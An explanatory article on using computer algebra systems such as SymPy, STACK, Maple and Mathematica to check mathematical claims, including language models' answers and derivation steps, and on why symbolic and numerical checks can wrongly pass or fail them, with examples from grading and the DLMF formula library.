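# Checking language models' mathematics with computer algebra, and when a passing check misleads

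## What is a computer algebra check, and what is it used for?

A computer algebra check is an automatic test of a mathematical claim by a computer algebra system (CAS), a program such as SymPy, Maple, Mathematica or Maxima that manipulates formulas exactly and can also evaluate them numerically. Most claims that need checking state, in effect, that two expressions are equal, and a CAS can test this in two ways. A symbolic check subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. A numerical check substitutes numbers for the variables, evaluates both expressions and compares the results.

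Mathematicians have used these checks to look for errors in published tables of formulas, and teachers have used them to mark homework. Developers now run them on the output of large language models to grade answers, to decide which answers to reward in training, and to catch wrong steps in derivations. The checks take little computation and don't require a second model, but they can pass a wrong claim or fail a correct one.

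### How a CAS stores formulas and numbers

A computer algebra system (CAS) stores a formula as a tree. *SymPy* (Meurer, Smith, Paprocki and colleagues, 2017), a paper on the free Python system of that name, gives the example xy + 2. The top node is an addition with two children, the number 2 and a product, whose own children are x and y. Operations such as simplification and integration are functions that take one tree and return another.

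Two mathematically equal formulas can therefore have different trees. For example, SymPy represents (x + 1)² as a power and x² + 2x + 1 as a sum, so its equality operator, which compares trees, returns False. A useful check has to do some algebra or arithmetic before it compares anything.

The arithmetic can be exact or approximate. In exact arithmetic, the system keeps 1/3 as a fraction and √2 as a symbol with known rules, so (√2)² is exactly 2. Floating-point arithmetic is approximate because it keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. Python's floating-point numbers have 53 binary digits, or roughly 16 decimal digits, and cannot store even 1.1 exactly. Printed to 30 digits, the stored value is 1.10000000000000008881784197001.

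An error that small rarely matters, but subtraction can make it significant. The SymPy paper gives the example of cos(e⁻¹⁰⁰) − 1, which is about −6.9 × 10⁻⁸⁸. The cosine is so close to 1 that a program that rounds it to 25 digits before subtracting gets exactly 0. SymPy gets the right value when the user asks for the whole expression at once, because it then raises its working precision until enough digits remain after the subtraction. This matters for a checker because it tests whether a difference is zero, and rounding too early can give zero when the difference isn't.

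### One identity, checked both ways

SymPy's documentation runs the symbolic check on the identity sin(2x) = 2 sin(x) cos(x) by applying the command simplify to sin(2x) − 2 sin(x) cos(x). The command returns 0. The calculation doesn't use a particular value of x, so the result holds for every x. When two expressions differ, the simplified difference can help locate the error. The SymPy tutorial subtracts x² − 2x + 1 from (x + 1)² and gets 4x, which points to the wrong sign on the 2x term.

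The table shows a numerical check of the same identity at three values of x. It also has a column for 2 sin(x), the formula a student who forgot the cosine might write.

| x | sin(2x) | 2 sin(x) cos(x) | 2 sin(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.841471 | 0.841471 | 0.958851 |
| 1 | 0.909297 | 0.909297 | 1.682942 |
| 2 | −0.756802 | −0.756802 | 1.818595 |

The correct formula agrees at all three points, and the first point is enough to rule out the wrong one. But sin(2x) and 2 sin(x) are both zero at 0, π and 2π, so a checker that used those three points would have passed the wrong formula. For this reason, checkers usually choose their points at random, as SymPy's equals method does.

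### Three kinds of claim

A computer algebra check often tests whether an answer matches a reference answer that somebody has already accepted as correct. STACK, a system for marking university mathematics, mostly works this way. STACK's *Equivalence answer tests* gives pseudocode for its central test, which returns true if simplify(ex1 − ex2) is 0 and false otherwise, where ex1 and ex2 are the student's and teacher's answers. The test doesn't use the question, so if the teacher's answer is wrong, a student who makes the same mistake passes.

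The checker tests an identity by comparing its left side with its right side, so it needs no answer key. An identity may be a formula in a handbook or a line in a derivation that turns one expression into another.

Other claims can be tested directly from their definitions. To check that 3 is a root of x² − 5x + 6, the CAS substitutes 3 for x and checks whether the result is 0. To check that (x − 1)eˣ is an antiderivative of xeˣ, it differentiates (x − 1)eˣ, gets eˣ + (x − 1)eˣ, and simplifies that to xeˣ. Finding an antiderivative may take ingenuity, but differentiating one is routine. This kind of test also works when a question has many right answers, as here, where adding a constant to an antiderivative gives another correct one.

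Such tests establish only the properties that their author thought to include. *Computer Aided Assessment of Mathematics Using STACK* (Sangwin, 2012) describes a question from Aalto University in Finland that asks for a polynomial joining two pieces of a curve smoothly. STACK tests five properties of the answer: that it is a cubic, passes through each of two given points, and has the right slope at each. Without any one of these tests, some wrong polynomials would pass. STACK's documentation gives another example, in which a teacher asks for all the roots of an equation. The system can substitute each of the student's answers into the equation, but the empty set passes this test because it contains nothing that could fail. The teacher has to check separately that no root is missing.

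Counterexamples are claims of this kind too. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a language model proposes a counterexample to a mathematical statement, and a program written for that statement tests whether it is one. One of the paper's authors checked 177 of the verdicts by hand and found that 99 of the 101 acceptances and 74 of the 76 rejections were right.

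### What a check can return

A check can end in four ways. In the strongest, the computer algebra system (CAS) reduces the difference between the two expressions to zero. This proves them equal if the system's rules are sound and apply to the values in question.

A weaker result is that two expressions agree numerically at the tested points. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a checker for models' derivations that labels this outcome "holds", and specifies that the label means numerical agreement, not a formal proof. How strong this evidence is depends on the points. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for programs that recover formulas from data, gives the example of x² and x² + log x, which slightly noisy data cannot distinguish when x is large. At x = 1,000,000, the logarithm adds about 14 to a value of a trillion.

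The third possibility is that the check shows that the expressions differ. One point is enough for this if both expressions are defined there and their values differ by more than rounding error could explain.

Finally, the check may give no verdict. The program may be unable to read the expression, run out of time, or simplify the difference as far as it can without establishing whether it is zero. Better software cannot eliminate this outcome entirely, because no algorithm can decide equality for every pair of elementary formulas. It happens even with fairly small expressions. STACK's documentation gives the example of ∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10), from Cardano's sixteenth-century algebra book. This number equals 2, as a pocket calculator suggests, but STACK's equivalence test cannot establish that. The documentation advises teachers to add a numerical test in such cases.

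Most systems can report that a check was inconclusive. A STACK test can return "fail" as well as true or false, according to STACK's *Answer tests*. SymPy's equals method can return None, according to SymPy's *Development Tips*, and Mathematica can leave an equation unevaluated, according to Wolfram's documentation. But a grade has to be right or wrong, so whoever writes a checker must reduce four outcomes to two. The usual choice is to count agreeing numbers as a pass, which can accept wrong answers, and a missing verdict as a failure, which can reject correct ones.

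A false acceptance is a wrong claim that the checker passes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker that treats two numbers as equal when they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand. When the reference answer was 10,000, it accepted 10,001. That tolerance would be generous but defensible for a measured length, whereas a count, such as the number of ways to seat a group of guests, has to be exact.

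A false rejection occurs when the checker marks a correct claim wrong. In one example from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the reference answer was −4ni, the model wrote −4in, and a SymPy-based checker rejected it. The paper attributes this to the order of the symbols and the different typesetting of the i. The typesetting is the more likely cause, since a computer algebra system that has parsed both expressions correctly can match the products in either order. Many failures blamed on algebra probably happen earlier, when the program converts typeset text into an expression tree.

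Xin also tracks coverage, the share of inputs on which a checker returns a verdict. Without that figure, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would seem reliable because it never accepted one.

### From marking homework to checking models

Published tables of formulas were an early target for these checks because a misprint in a handbook can cause errors in other people's calculations for years. Researchers have translated such collections, including the library of special functions kept by NIST, the American standards institute, into code for computer algebra systems and tested them entry by entry.

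Teaching systems checked many more answers, most of them short. Sangwin recounts that the CALM system at Heriot-Watt University compared a student's expression with the correct one at random points, and that its designers had to write even their own code to evaluate expressions. Passmore, Brookshaw and Butler name AiM, a Maple-based system from around 2000, as the first to mark answers with a full CAS. STACK followed, using Maxima. Sangwin thinks the numerical method is quite safe in the classroom, because students' expressions are usually simple and a chance match is very unlikely.

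Isaac Physics, a free learning platform that the University of Cambridge launched in 2014, ran into several of the difficulties at once. (It now covers other subjects as Isaac Science, and more than 3,000 British schools use it each year, according to the university's *200 millionth Isaac Science question*, 2025.) In Isaac Physics' *Marking Maths, Part 2*, the developer James Sharkey describes a question whose expected answer was F/m, a force divided by a mass. SymPy returned "not equal" for a test entry that was equal to F/m but deliberately complicated, with square roots of 3, a square root of F/m and a G that cancelled out.

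SymPy rejected the match because it treats a variable as any complex number unless the user declares otherwise, and √(x²) does not always equal x for such numbers. For example, when x = −1, √(x²) is 1. The two expressions are equal for a mass and the size of a force, which are never negative, so by the standards of a physics lesson this was a false rejection.

Sharkey realized from this that a "not equal" result from SymPy could mean either that the expressions differ or only that SymPy had failed to simplify them far enough. Sharkey therefore added a numerical check, which evaluates both expressions at random points and flags close matches for a person to review. The check also had to assign values to G, although the expected answer contains no G, because the program could not detect in advance that G would cancel.

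A test of equality also does not check whether an answer is in the required form. A student asked to factorise an expression could return it unchanged and pass, and a teacher who wants F/m does not want a long expression full of square roots that is equal to it. Isaac Physics added a separate test of form for such questions.

Computer algebra checks work in much the same way for language models, except that no one reviews the doubtful cases by hand. Their most familiar use is scoring benchmarks. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) counts an answer as correct if its difference from the reference simplifies to zero. Because simplification can miss a true equality, it sends the rejected answers to three language models, which decide by majority. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), which compares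 39 models, uses a similar procedure with one model as judge. In both, language models can overturn a rejection by the CAS but don't review the answers it passed.

The same kind of program can also be used to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem, a checker compares its final answer with the reference, and the result becomes the reward used to adjust the model, as *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes. Xin points out that the same checker is often used for both scoring and training. If it accepts a wrong answer, it inflates the model's benchmark score or, in training, rewards the model for being wrong. Most errors by rule-based checkers are rejections of correct answers, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on checker errors.

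Checks on individual steps are the newest of the three uses. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) recomputes each calculation in a model's solution, allowing a relative error of one part in 100,000, and checks that the units match. It uses a neural network to assess whether the calculation was the right one to do.

Elimelech and colleagues check steps while the model is still writing. Their program picks completed equations out of the text, splits a chain such as a = b = c into pairs, and skips definitions and equations to be solved, which are not meant as identities. SymPy then evaluates both sides of each remaining equation at sampled values, which takes about 25 milliseconds. If the values disagree, the program deletes whatever the model has written since the faulty step and adds a short note that the line is wrong, sometimes with the two conflicting numbers, and the model continues from there.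 If the check is inconclusive, the program leaves the text unchanged.

On 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, this raised the share of correct answers from 62.4% to 68.0% for the best of three open models, from 45.2% to 48.2% for the next, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for the weakest. The gains came almost entirely from answers in which the checker had flagged an equation. The checker checks each equation without using the problem or the preceding lines, so a model that misreads the question but calculates correctly will pass every check.

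## What can each kind of check prove?

A symbolic check can prove that two expressions are equal, and a numerical check can prove that they differ. What else either check can prove depends on the formulas. For example, a program can always decide whether two polynomials are equal, but no program can decide equality for all formulas that combine polynomials, sines and absolute values.

### Formulas with a canonical form

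A CAS can decide whether two polynomials are equal by rewriting both in a canonical form, a standard form that is identical for equal polynomials. The system multiplies out the brackets, collects like terms and puts the terms in a fixed order. For example, (x − 1)(x² + x + 1) becomes x³ − 1. The polynomials are equal if their canonical forms match and different if even one coefficient differs, so for polynomials a symbolic check can prove either result.

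Two rational functions (quotients of polynomials) a/b and c/d are equal exactly when ad − bc is the zero polynomial, so comparing them reduces to the polynomial case. They then have the same value wherever neither denominator is zero. For example, x − 1 and (x² − 1)/(x + 1) are equal by this test, although the second has no value at x = −1.

The procedure always works in principle, but it can be slow. Multiplying out (x − a)⁶⁰⁰⁰ gives 6,001 terms, and a product of several such powers gives far more. STACK therefore tries to factor the difference instead of expanding it, and checks whether any factor is zero. Factoring can also take too long, so teachers can switch it off. This prevents timeouts but weakens the test.

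### Richardson's theorem

For larger classes of formulas, there may be no procedure at all. In 1968, Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every expression in a certain class, whether it equals zero for all real x. The class consists of expressions built from x, the rational numbers, π and ln 2 using addition, subtraction, multiplication, composition (putting one function inside another), the sine, the exponential and the absolute value. Most computer algebra systems handle all these functions, and a system without an absolute value function could express it as √(x²).

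The proof turns a question about whole numbers into a question about functions. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation, such as a³ + b³ + c³ = 42, has a solution in whole numbers. But sin(πa) is zero exactly when a is a whole number, so sines can express the condition that the unknowns are whole. One can then construct a function f that is negative somewhere exactly when the equation has a solution, so |f| − f is zero everywhere exactly when it has none. An algorithm that could always recognize zero would therefore decide whether any such equation has a whole-number solution, which is impossible.

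By 1968, mathematicians had proved that impossibility only for equations with unknowns in the exponents, so Richardson's class includes the exponential and ln 2. They extended the result to polynomial equations in 1970, and B. F. Caviness then pointed out that Richardson's theorem holds without the exponential or ln 2.

The theorem rules out an algorithm that confirms every true equality in the class, but a program can still prove that two expressions differ whenever they do. If they differ, they differ at some rational value of x. A program that tries one value after another, with more and more digits and strict bounds on its rounding errors, will eventually find such a value. The search can take arbitrarily long, and it never ends if the expressions are equal.

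Few failures in practice involve Richardson's theorem. In *A Flawed Dataset for Symbolic Equation Verification*, Davis (2021) examined a method of generating equations for training and testing neural networks, and judged the undecidable cases "exceedingly rare". STACK cannot show that Cardano's number ∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10) equals 2, but this case is decidable. If u is the number, cubing it gives u³ = 20 − 6u, whose only real solution is 2.

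Exact methods can test whether any algebraic number, meaning a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, is zero. According to Wolfram Research's *PossibleZeroQ* (2007), Mathematica's function for testing whether a number is zero offers these methods as an option. By default, the function may use approximations instead, and it can return True for a number that is only close to zero.

### Why a simplifier can miss an equality, or invent one

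General simplifiers are heuristic. They apply rewriting rules, such as sin²x + cos²x = 1, in an order their programmers have found useful, and stop when no rule seems to help. They can therefore miss a true equality if proving it requires a rule that the program lacks or never applies.

STACK's *AlgEquiv*, a list of the results of the system's own test cases, contains errors in both directions.

| Expressions | STACK's result | What is true |
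|---|---|---|
| cot(π/20) + cot(π/24) − cot(π/10) and √1 + √2 + √3 + √4 + √5 + √6 | Not equal | Equal, about 10.83 |
| log\|x² − 9\| and log\|x − 3\| + log\|x + 3\| | Not equal | Equal except at x = 3 and x = −3, where neither has a value |
| log(a²b) and 2 log(a) + log(b) | Equal | Different when a = −1 and b = 1 |
| 1/√x and √(1/x) | Equal | Different when x = −1, if the variable may be negative |

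STACK confirms the cotangent identity if the teacher adds a command called trigeval, but it doesn't do the necessary algebra by default.

The last two rows are false acceptances by a symbolic check. At a = −1 and b = 1, log(a²b) = log 1 = 0, but 2 log(−1) has no real value and is 2πi in complex arithmetic. The rule that STACK applies is correct for positive numbers, but the question doesn't restrict a to positive numbers. The square roots are a milder case because, as real-valued functions, both sides require a positive x and agree there. In complex arithmetic they differ at x = −1, where 1/√x is −i and √(1/x) is i.

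Software bugs can also produce a false zero. In PTC Community's *symbolic bug 83348* (2018), users of the engineering program Mathcad discussed a wrong result involving (133 − 3√1965)⁴. This term is about 0.00000005, but a symbolic simplification had apparently turned it into an exact zero.

### Special functions that allow automatic proofs

Many of the special functions used in physics and engineering are holonomic, and software can prove identities between holonomic functions by a fixed procedure. A function is holonomic if it satisfies a linear differential equation with polynomial coefficients. The sine is holonomic because its second derivative plus the sine itself is zero. Exponentials, logarithms, Bessel functions and Legendre polynomials are holonomic too. Sums and products of holonomic functions are also holonomic, and algorithms can compute their differential equations from those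 of the parts.

To prove that f = g, the system finds a differential equation for f − g and then checks a few starting values. For example, sin²x, cos²x and 1 all satisfy y‴ + 4y′ = 0, so the difference sin²x + cos²x − 1 does too. A solution's value and first two derivatives at x = 0 determine it everywhere, so checking those three numbers is enough to prove the identity. All three are 0 for this difference, so it is zero for every x.

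A related method handles sums. Doron Zeilberger published an algorithm in 1990 that finds recurrences for sums of terms such as binomial coefficients, the numbers C(n, k) of ways to choose k things from n. In the simplest version, due to Zeilberger and Herbert Wilf, the program also produces a second function that makes the proof easy to check. To prove that C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n) = 2ⁿ, let F(n, k) be C(n, k)/2ⁿ. The claim is now that the values of F for a given n add up to 1. The algorithm finds G(n, k) = −C(n, k − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹, which satisfies

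F(n + 1, k) − F(n, k) = G(n, k + 1) − G(n, k).

When we sum this equation over all k, the right side cancels to zero because each G appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum of F is therefore the same for every n, and at n = 0 it is 1. Once an algorithm has found G, we can check it using only the algebra of rational functions, because dividing the equation by F(n, k) removes the binomial coefficients.

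These methods don't cover every function. The tangent is not holonomic, and composing two holonomic functions often gives one that isn't, such as sin(sin x). When the differential equation has a singular point, as the equation for the logarithm does at zero, starting values on one side of that point don't determine the solution on the other, so the proof covers only the side where they were checked.

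### Polynomials at random points

The theory behind numerical checks is also strongest for polynomials. A polynomial of degree 10 in one variable has at most 10 roots. Suppose a false identity equates two polynomials whose difference has degree 10, and a program tests it at a value of x picked at random from a set of 1,000 numbers. At most 10 of those numbers make the difference zero, so the false identity passes with a probability of at most 1 in 100. The probability that it passes three independent draws is at most 1 in 1,000,000.

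Counting roots doesn't work with several variables, because a polynomial can then have infinitely many. For example, xy is zero whenever x = 0 or y = 0. The Schwartz-Zippel lemma still gives the same bound. *Spot checking polynomial identities* (Cook, 2026) states it for a nonzero polynomial of total degree d, meaning that the exponents in any one term add up to at most d. If a program picks each variable's value at random from a finite set S, the polynomial is zero with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the number of elements in S. Cook's main statement takes S to be a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, but the lemma also covers finite sets of ordinary numbers.

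The polynomial xy has degree 2, so if x and y are chosen at random from the whole numbers 0 to 999, the bound on the probability that xy equals zero is 2 in 1,000. Of the 1,000,000 possible pairs, 1,999 contain a zero, so the true probability is just below the bound.

In the proof for two variables, k is the highest power of x in the polynomial. The coefficient of xᵏ is a nonzero polynomial in y of degree at most d − k, so a random y makes it zero with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If it isn't zero, substituting y leaves a polynomial in x of degree k, which a random x makes zero with probability at most k/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|. Repeating the argument extends the proof to more variables, one at a time.

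An early version of the lemma came from software testing. Lipton (2009), in *the curious history of the schwartz zippel lemma*, recalls that he and Richard DeMillo proved a weaker bound in a 1978 paper, dn/|S|, where n is the number of variables. With five variables, degree 10 and 1,000 numbers, that bound is 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 100. Lipton and DeMillo didn't state it as a lemma, because they expected a formal-looking paper to put off software engineers.

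The lemma gives the probability that a false identity passes, which can be much lower than the probability that a passing identity is false. Suppose a checker receives 10,000 claims, of which 100 are true, and each false claim has a 1 in 100 chance of passing. All 100 true claims pass, and so do about 99 of the false ones, so nearly half of the passes are wrong. With three draws per claim, the expected number of false passes falls to about 0.01.

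The bound also needs a limit on the degree, and a short formula can have a very high one. Squaring x ten times gives x¹⁰²⁴, and a set of 1,000 numbers gives no useful bound for that degree. A larger set solves the problem. Cook's example is arithmetic modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19, a prime used in cryptography, where a single evaluation can be convincing.

Checking enough points can prove that two polynomials in one variable are equal. If their difference has degree at most 10 and is exactly zero at 11 different points, random or not, it must be the zero polynomial, because any other would have at most 10 roots.

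### Random points for other functions

The Schwartz-Zippel lemma doesn't apply to sines, exponentials or logarithms, which have no degree. The identity theorem for analytic functions takes its place. A function is analytic in a region if, near every point of the region, it equals a power series, a kind of polynomial with infinitely many terms. According to the theorem, if two functions are analytic in a connected region and agree at infinitely many points that crowd together around a point of the region, they agree throughout it. (A region is connected if one can travel between any two of its points without leaving it.)

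The zeros of a nonzero analytic function of one variable are isolated. Near a zero c, the function equals (x − c)ᵐ times another function that isn't zero at c, so there are no other zeros close to c. A closed, bounded interval inside the region therefore contains only finitely many zeros, and a real number drawn at random from it has probability zero of being one of them. If a program could calculate exactly, testing one random point would almost surely expose a false identity. With several variables the zeros can form curves or surfaces, but these fill no area or volume, so the conclusion is the same.

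This result depends on three assumptions that real checkers often break.

The difference between the two sides of the equation has to be analytic throughout one connected region. The absolute value is analytic for positive numbers and for negative numbers, but not at zero, so an identity that holds on one side of zero may fail on the other. *Re: zeroequiv* (Smith, 2002) quotes a message in which Barton Willis used Maxima's function zeroequiv to test whether x − |x| is zero. It returned TRUE after trying only the point 885. It returned the same result for x|x| − x² after trying only 938. Both expressions are zero for every positive x and nonzero for every negative x. The function drew its points from the whole numbers from 0 to 999, so more draws from that range would not have helped. If draws were spread evenly over positive and negative numbers, each point would expose the error half the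 time, and 20 points would miss it less than once in a million tries.

A developer in the Maxima mailing list thread *Zeroequiv and sf bug 593530* traces zeroequiv to an idea of Richardson's and warns that it isn't robust for expressions that are not analytic. Branch cuts cause the same trouble for complex numbers, because the jump at a cut can make an identity hold on one side and fail on the other.

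The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but most checkers round their results and accept any difference below a tolerance. A nonzero function can stay below that tolerance over most of its domain. A reply in the Maxima mailing list's *Re: zeroequiv* thread gives the example of sin(x)¹⁰⁰⁰. This function reaches 1 at π/2, but it is smaller than one-millionth for about 89% of random values of x. A checker with that tolerance would accept it as zero at three random points in a row about 72% of the time. Zeroequiv correctly returned false for this function, but it accepted sin(x + 1/1000) − sin(x), which can be as large as 0.001, according to the Maxima mailing list's *numerical testing of identity* (2012).

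A claim without variables has no values to pick at random, so repeating the same numerical check adds no evidence. Davis mentions Ramanujan's approximation 22π⁴ ≈ 2143, which is accurate to within three-millionths. A checker that compares only the first nine digits will accept the two numbers as equal every time, but one that compares more digits will detect the difference.

Finally, the checker has to choose the points at random. If it always uses 1, 2 and 3, and the right answer is x², the wrong answer x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) passes every time. Fixed points are less of a problem when a false match has minor consequences. Kahlmeyer and colleagues compared generated formulas at 100 fixed points to remove duplicates from ERBench, their formula-recovery benchmark. A chance match there would only remove a usable formula.

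Davis still considers evaluating at random points an excellent test for short equations. At x = 1.6, sin²(sin x) + cos²(sin x) comes out as 1, while sin²(sin x) + cos³(sin x) comes out as 0.8657, so a single point is enough to tell the true equation from the false one. Davis guesses that a few lines of code would be right 99.9999% of the time on the equations for which other researchers had reported about 98% accuracy with neural networks. But Davis expects the method to become unreliable as random equations get longer, because of the limits of floating-point arithmetic.

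### Random tests without rounding

A random test can avoid rounding by using whole numbers modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. The computer scientist Gaston Gonnet wrote about random tests in *Determining Equivalence of Expressions in Random Polynomial Time* (1984) and *New results for random determination of equivalence of expressions* (1986). Gonnet also wrote the Maple command testeq. Monagan explains in *Improving "testeq"* that the command substitutes random numbers for the variables and calculates modulo a prime.

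Monagan's example is e²ˣx(x − 1) − (eˣ)²(x² − x), for which testeq returns true. To see how remainders can test such an expression, we can divide by the prime 101, set x to 5 and replace e with 2, since 2²ˣ = (2ˣ)² just as e²ˣ = (eˣ)². Then e²ˣ becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves the remainder 14. Multiplying 14 by 5 × 4 gives 280, which leaves 78. The other product also leaves 78, so the difference is 0. If someone had mistakenly written eˣ instead of e²ˣ in the first product, that product would be 32 × 20 = 640, which leaves 34, and the difference would no longer be 0.

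These calculations are exact, so a true identity always gives zero as long as the replacements obey every rule the identity relies on. A false identity may also give zero by chance, but a larger prime and more draws make that less likely.

Square roots are harder to replace. Modulo 7, the number 3 has no square root. The number 2 has two, 3 and 4, but neither counts as positive, so a program can't follow the convention that √2 means the positive root. Monagan lists square roots and trigonometric functions among the things testeq did not handle properly, and proposes extensions for them.

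*Probabilistic Equivalence Verification Approach for Automatic Mathematical Solution Assessment* (Nguyen, Hui and Fong, 2013) applies random testing to marking students' answers. It reports that the method never rejects a correct answer, accepts a wrong one only with small probability, and outperforms popular techniques in Maple and Mathematica. A random test can guarantee that it never rejects a correct answer if both answers have values at the chosen points and the arithmetic is either exact or allows for the largest possible rounding error. An ordinary floating-point comparison with a fixed tolerance does not guarantee this.

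### A direct comparison

ERBench's developers compared symbolic and numerical checks on the same formulas. Their benchmark counts a formula as recovered if it differs from the original only by a constant offset or a constant factor, so x² + 5 and 3x² both count as recovering x². The symbolic check uses SymPy to simplify the difference and the ratio of the two formulas, and passes if either becomes a constant. The numerical check evaluates the difference and the ratio at 1,000 random points, with every variable between −100 and 100, and passes if either barely varies.

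Kahlmeyer and colleagues state that the symbolic check can reject correct formulas but never accepts incorrect ones, and that the numerical check can accept incorrect formulas but never rejects correct ones. If so, the true share of recovered formulas must lie between the two results. In practice, they found no difference between the two.

They also tested both checks on a set of physics formulas known as the Feynman problems. They made equivalent versions with SymPy commands such as expand and factor, and wrong versions by replacing the first variable, x₀, with x₀ + 1. Both classified every pair correctly. The symbolic check took 2.55 seconds on average and the numerical one 0.03 seconds, so the benchmark now uses only the numerical check.

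The experiment used easy cases. SymPy had produced the equivalent versions, so it probably had the rules to reverse the changes. The wrong versions all had the same kind of error, and adding 1 to a variable usually changes a formula's values substantially. The experiment therefore shows that the numerical check is fast and catches this error, but it can't show how well either check handles small differences, branch cuts or unfamiliar rewritings.

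Neither half of the claim holds in general. STACK's symbolic check falsely accepts log(a²b) = 2 log(a) + log(b). SymPy handles logarithms and roots more cautiously because it allows variables to be complex by default. But if a developer declares the variables positive, SymPy can use the same rule, and the result is then correct only for positive values. A symbolic check has no false acceptances if the system has no bugs and its rules are valid for all the values in question.

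Numerical checks can reject true identities because of rounding. SymPy can prove that (x − 50)¹⁰ equals its expanded form by multiplying out the brackets. But at x = 51, where both forms equal 1, the expanded form contains a term of about 2.7 × 10¹⁹. Neighbouring floating-point numbers of that size are 4,096 apart, so the calculated sum can be wrong by thousands. The difference and ratio between the two forms then vary far too much to pass a numerical check.

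The range of the test points matters too. The ERBench paper uses the formula log(5 − √(x₀² + x₁²)) to explain how it finds valid inputs. This formula has a real value only inside a circle of radius 5. On average, only about 2 of 1,000 random points with coordinates between −100 and 100 fall inside that circle. If a checker tests 1,000 such points and discards those without a real value, its result is based on about two comparisons.

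The difference in speed is a good reason to run the numerical check first, but not to drop the symbolic one. In *Equivalence test* (Smith and Durchholz, 2015), the SymPy developer Chris Smith describes a routine that works in this order. It tries random values to see whether an expression is nonzero, and it tries to prove that the expression is zero only if those values don't settle the question. Joachim Durchholz suggested calling such a numerical test "stochastically_zero" so that users would know it is probabilistic.

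## How did the method perform on a library of known formulas?

The most extensive tests of computer algebra checks on published mathematics used the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), NIST's online reference on special functions. Specialists wrote and edited its 36 chapters. Almost all of its formulas are correct, so the tests show how often a check fails to confirm a true formula.

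A group that included André Greiner-Petter and NIST's Howard Cohl ran two such tests. They confirmed about a quarter of the formulas with Maple in 2018, and about 30% of a larger set with Mathematica in 2022. Most of the others went unconfirmed because the software could not translate or simplify them, or tested them at values where they don't apply. The tests also exposed a wrong sign in the DLMF and several bugs in Maple and Mathematica.

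### Translating the formulas

A computer algebra system cannot compute with a formula as it appears on the page. In LaTeX, the typesetting language most mathematicians use, a Jacobi polynomial is a capital P with small symbols above and below it. Maple needs JacobiP(n, alpha, beta, x), which names the function and lists its arguments in order. The special LaTeX command for each function in the DLMF's source files makes this conversion easier.

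The group's translator, LaCASt, replaces each of these commands with a pattern the group wrote by hand for Maple or Mathematica. If the system lacks a function, the pattern can use the function's definition. For example, Maple has no Gudermannian function, so LaCASt writes arctan(sinh x).

The group first tested DLMF formulas to find mistakes in LaCASt. Greiner-Petter, Schubotz and colleagues explain in *Semantic Preserving Bijective Mappings for Expressions involving Special Functions* (2019) that translating a formula into Maple and back doesn't reveal every mistake. If a translator swapped every sine and cosine, translating back would undo the error. But the identity sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v would become cos(u + v) = cos u sin v + sin u cos v, which is false when u and v are both 0. Some identities, such as sin²x + cos²x = 1, would stay true and so would not reveal the swap.

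The test can expose an error in either the DLMF or Maple, but a failure doesn't show where the error is, so someone has to investigate.

### The first test

Cohl, Greiner-Petter and Schubotz (2018), in *Automated Symbolic and Numerical Testing of DLMF Formulae using Computer Algebra Systems*, started with 9,919 formulas. They removed those with sums, integrals, limits and other notation that the software could not handle, which left 4,078. LaCASt translated 2,405 of these into Maple.

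Maple's simplify command confirmed 481 of the translated formulas. The number rose to 660 when the program rewrote the formulas before simplifying them, for example by expressing sines as exponentials.

The group then tested the other 1,745 numerically, usually with the values −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for each variable. When the DLMF gave a condition such as 0 < x < 1, the program chose a value that met it, in this case ½. Another 418 formulas passed, and in 892 cases the result exceeded the tolerance of 0.001.

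One of those 892 formulas was wrong. Equation 14.5.14 concerns a Ferrers function, a relative of the Legendre polynomials. For the function Q of degree ν and order −½, the correct equation is

Q(cos θ) = √(π/(2 sin θ)) × cos((ν + ½)θ)/(ν + ½).

The DLMF had an extra minus sign in front of the right side. When ν and θ are both 0.5, the correct value is about 1.589 and the DLMF's version gave −1.589, so a numerical check would have caught the error even with a loose tolerance. The printed handbook of 2010 had the same error. Greiner-Petter reported it in April 2017, and the editors corrected it that September, according to the DLMF's *Errata* (2025).

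The program also found a missing comma in the condition for equation 10.16.7, which listed the excluded values as "−1, −2 −3, …". It caught the error without doing any algebra, because the condition didn't match any pattern the program recognized.

Readers found other errors that the test could not have caught. According to the DLMF errata, they reported in 2019 that equation 17.9.3 lacked a term and equation 23.12.2 lacked a factor of 2. The test covered neither equation, because LaCASt had translated nothing from Chapter 17 and the group had excluded formulas with an unspecified remainder, such as the O(q⁴) in equation 23.12.2.

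### How the second test worked

For the second test, Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues extended LaCASt to sums, products, limits, integrals and more kinds of derivative, and added Mathematica (*Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, 2022).

The program started with 9,977 formulas. It split chains such as f = g = h into f = g and g = h, and split formulas with a ± sign into two, which produced 10,930 cases. It then removed 4,307 that it could not usefully test, including approximations, formulas containing "…", and formulas that used none of the DLMF's special commands, leaving 6,623.

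Next, the program collected the conditions that the DLMF attaches to each formula and to the definitions of the functions in it. For example, equation 11.5.2 contains Γ(ν + ½), where Γ is the gamma function. The DLMF's integral for Γ(z) requires z to have a positive real part, so the program required the same of ν + ½.

These inherited conditions can be too strict. Equation 5.4.3 gives the absolute value of Γ(iy) for real y. The real part of iy is always 0, so no value of y meets the inherited condition, and the program has nothing to test. The equation is still correct, because the gamma function is defined beyond the region where that integral applies.

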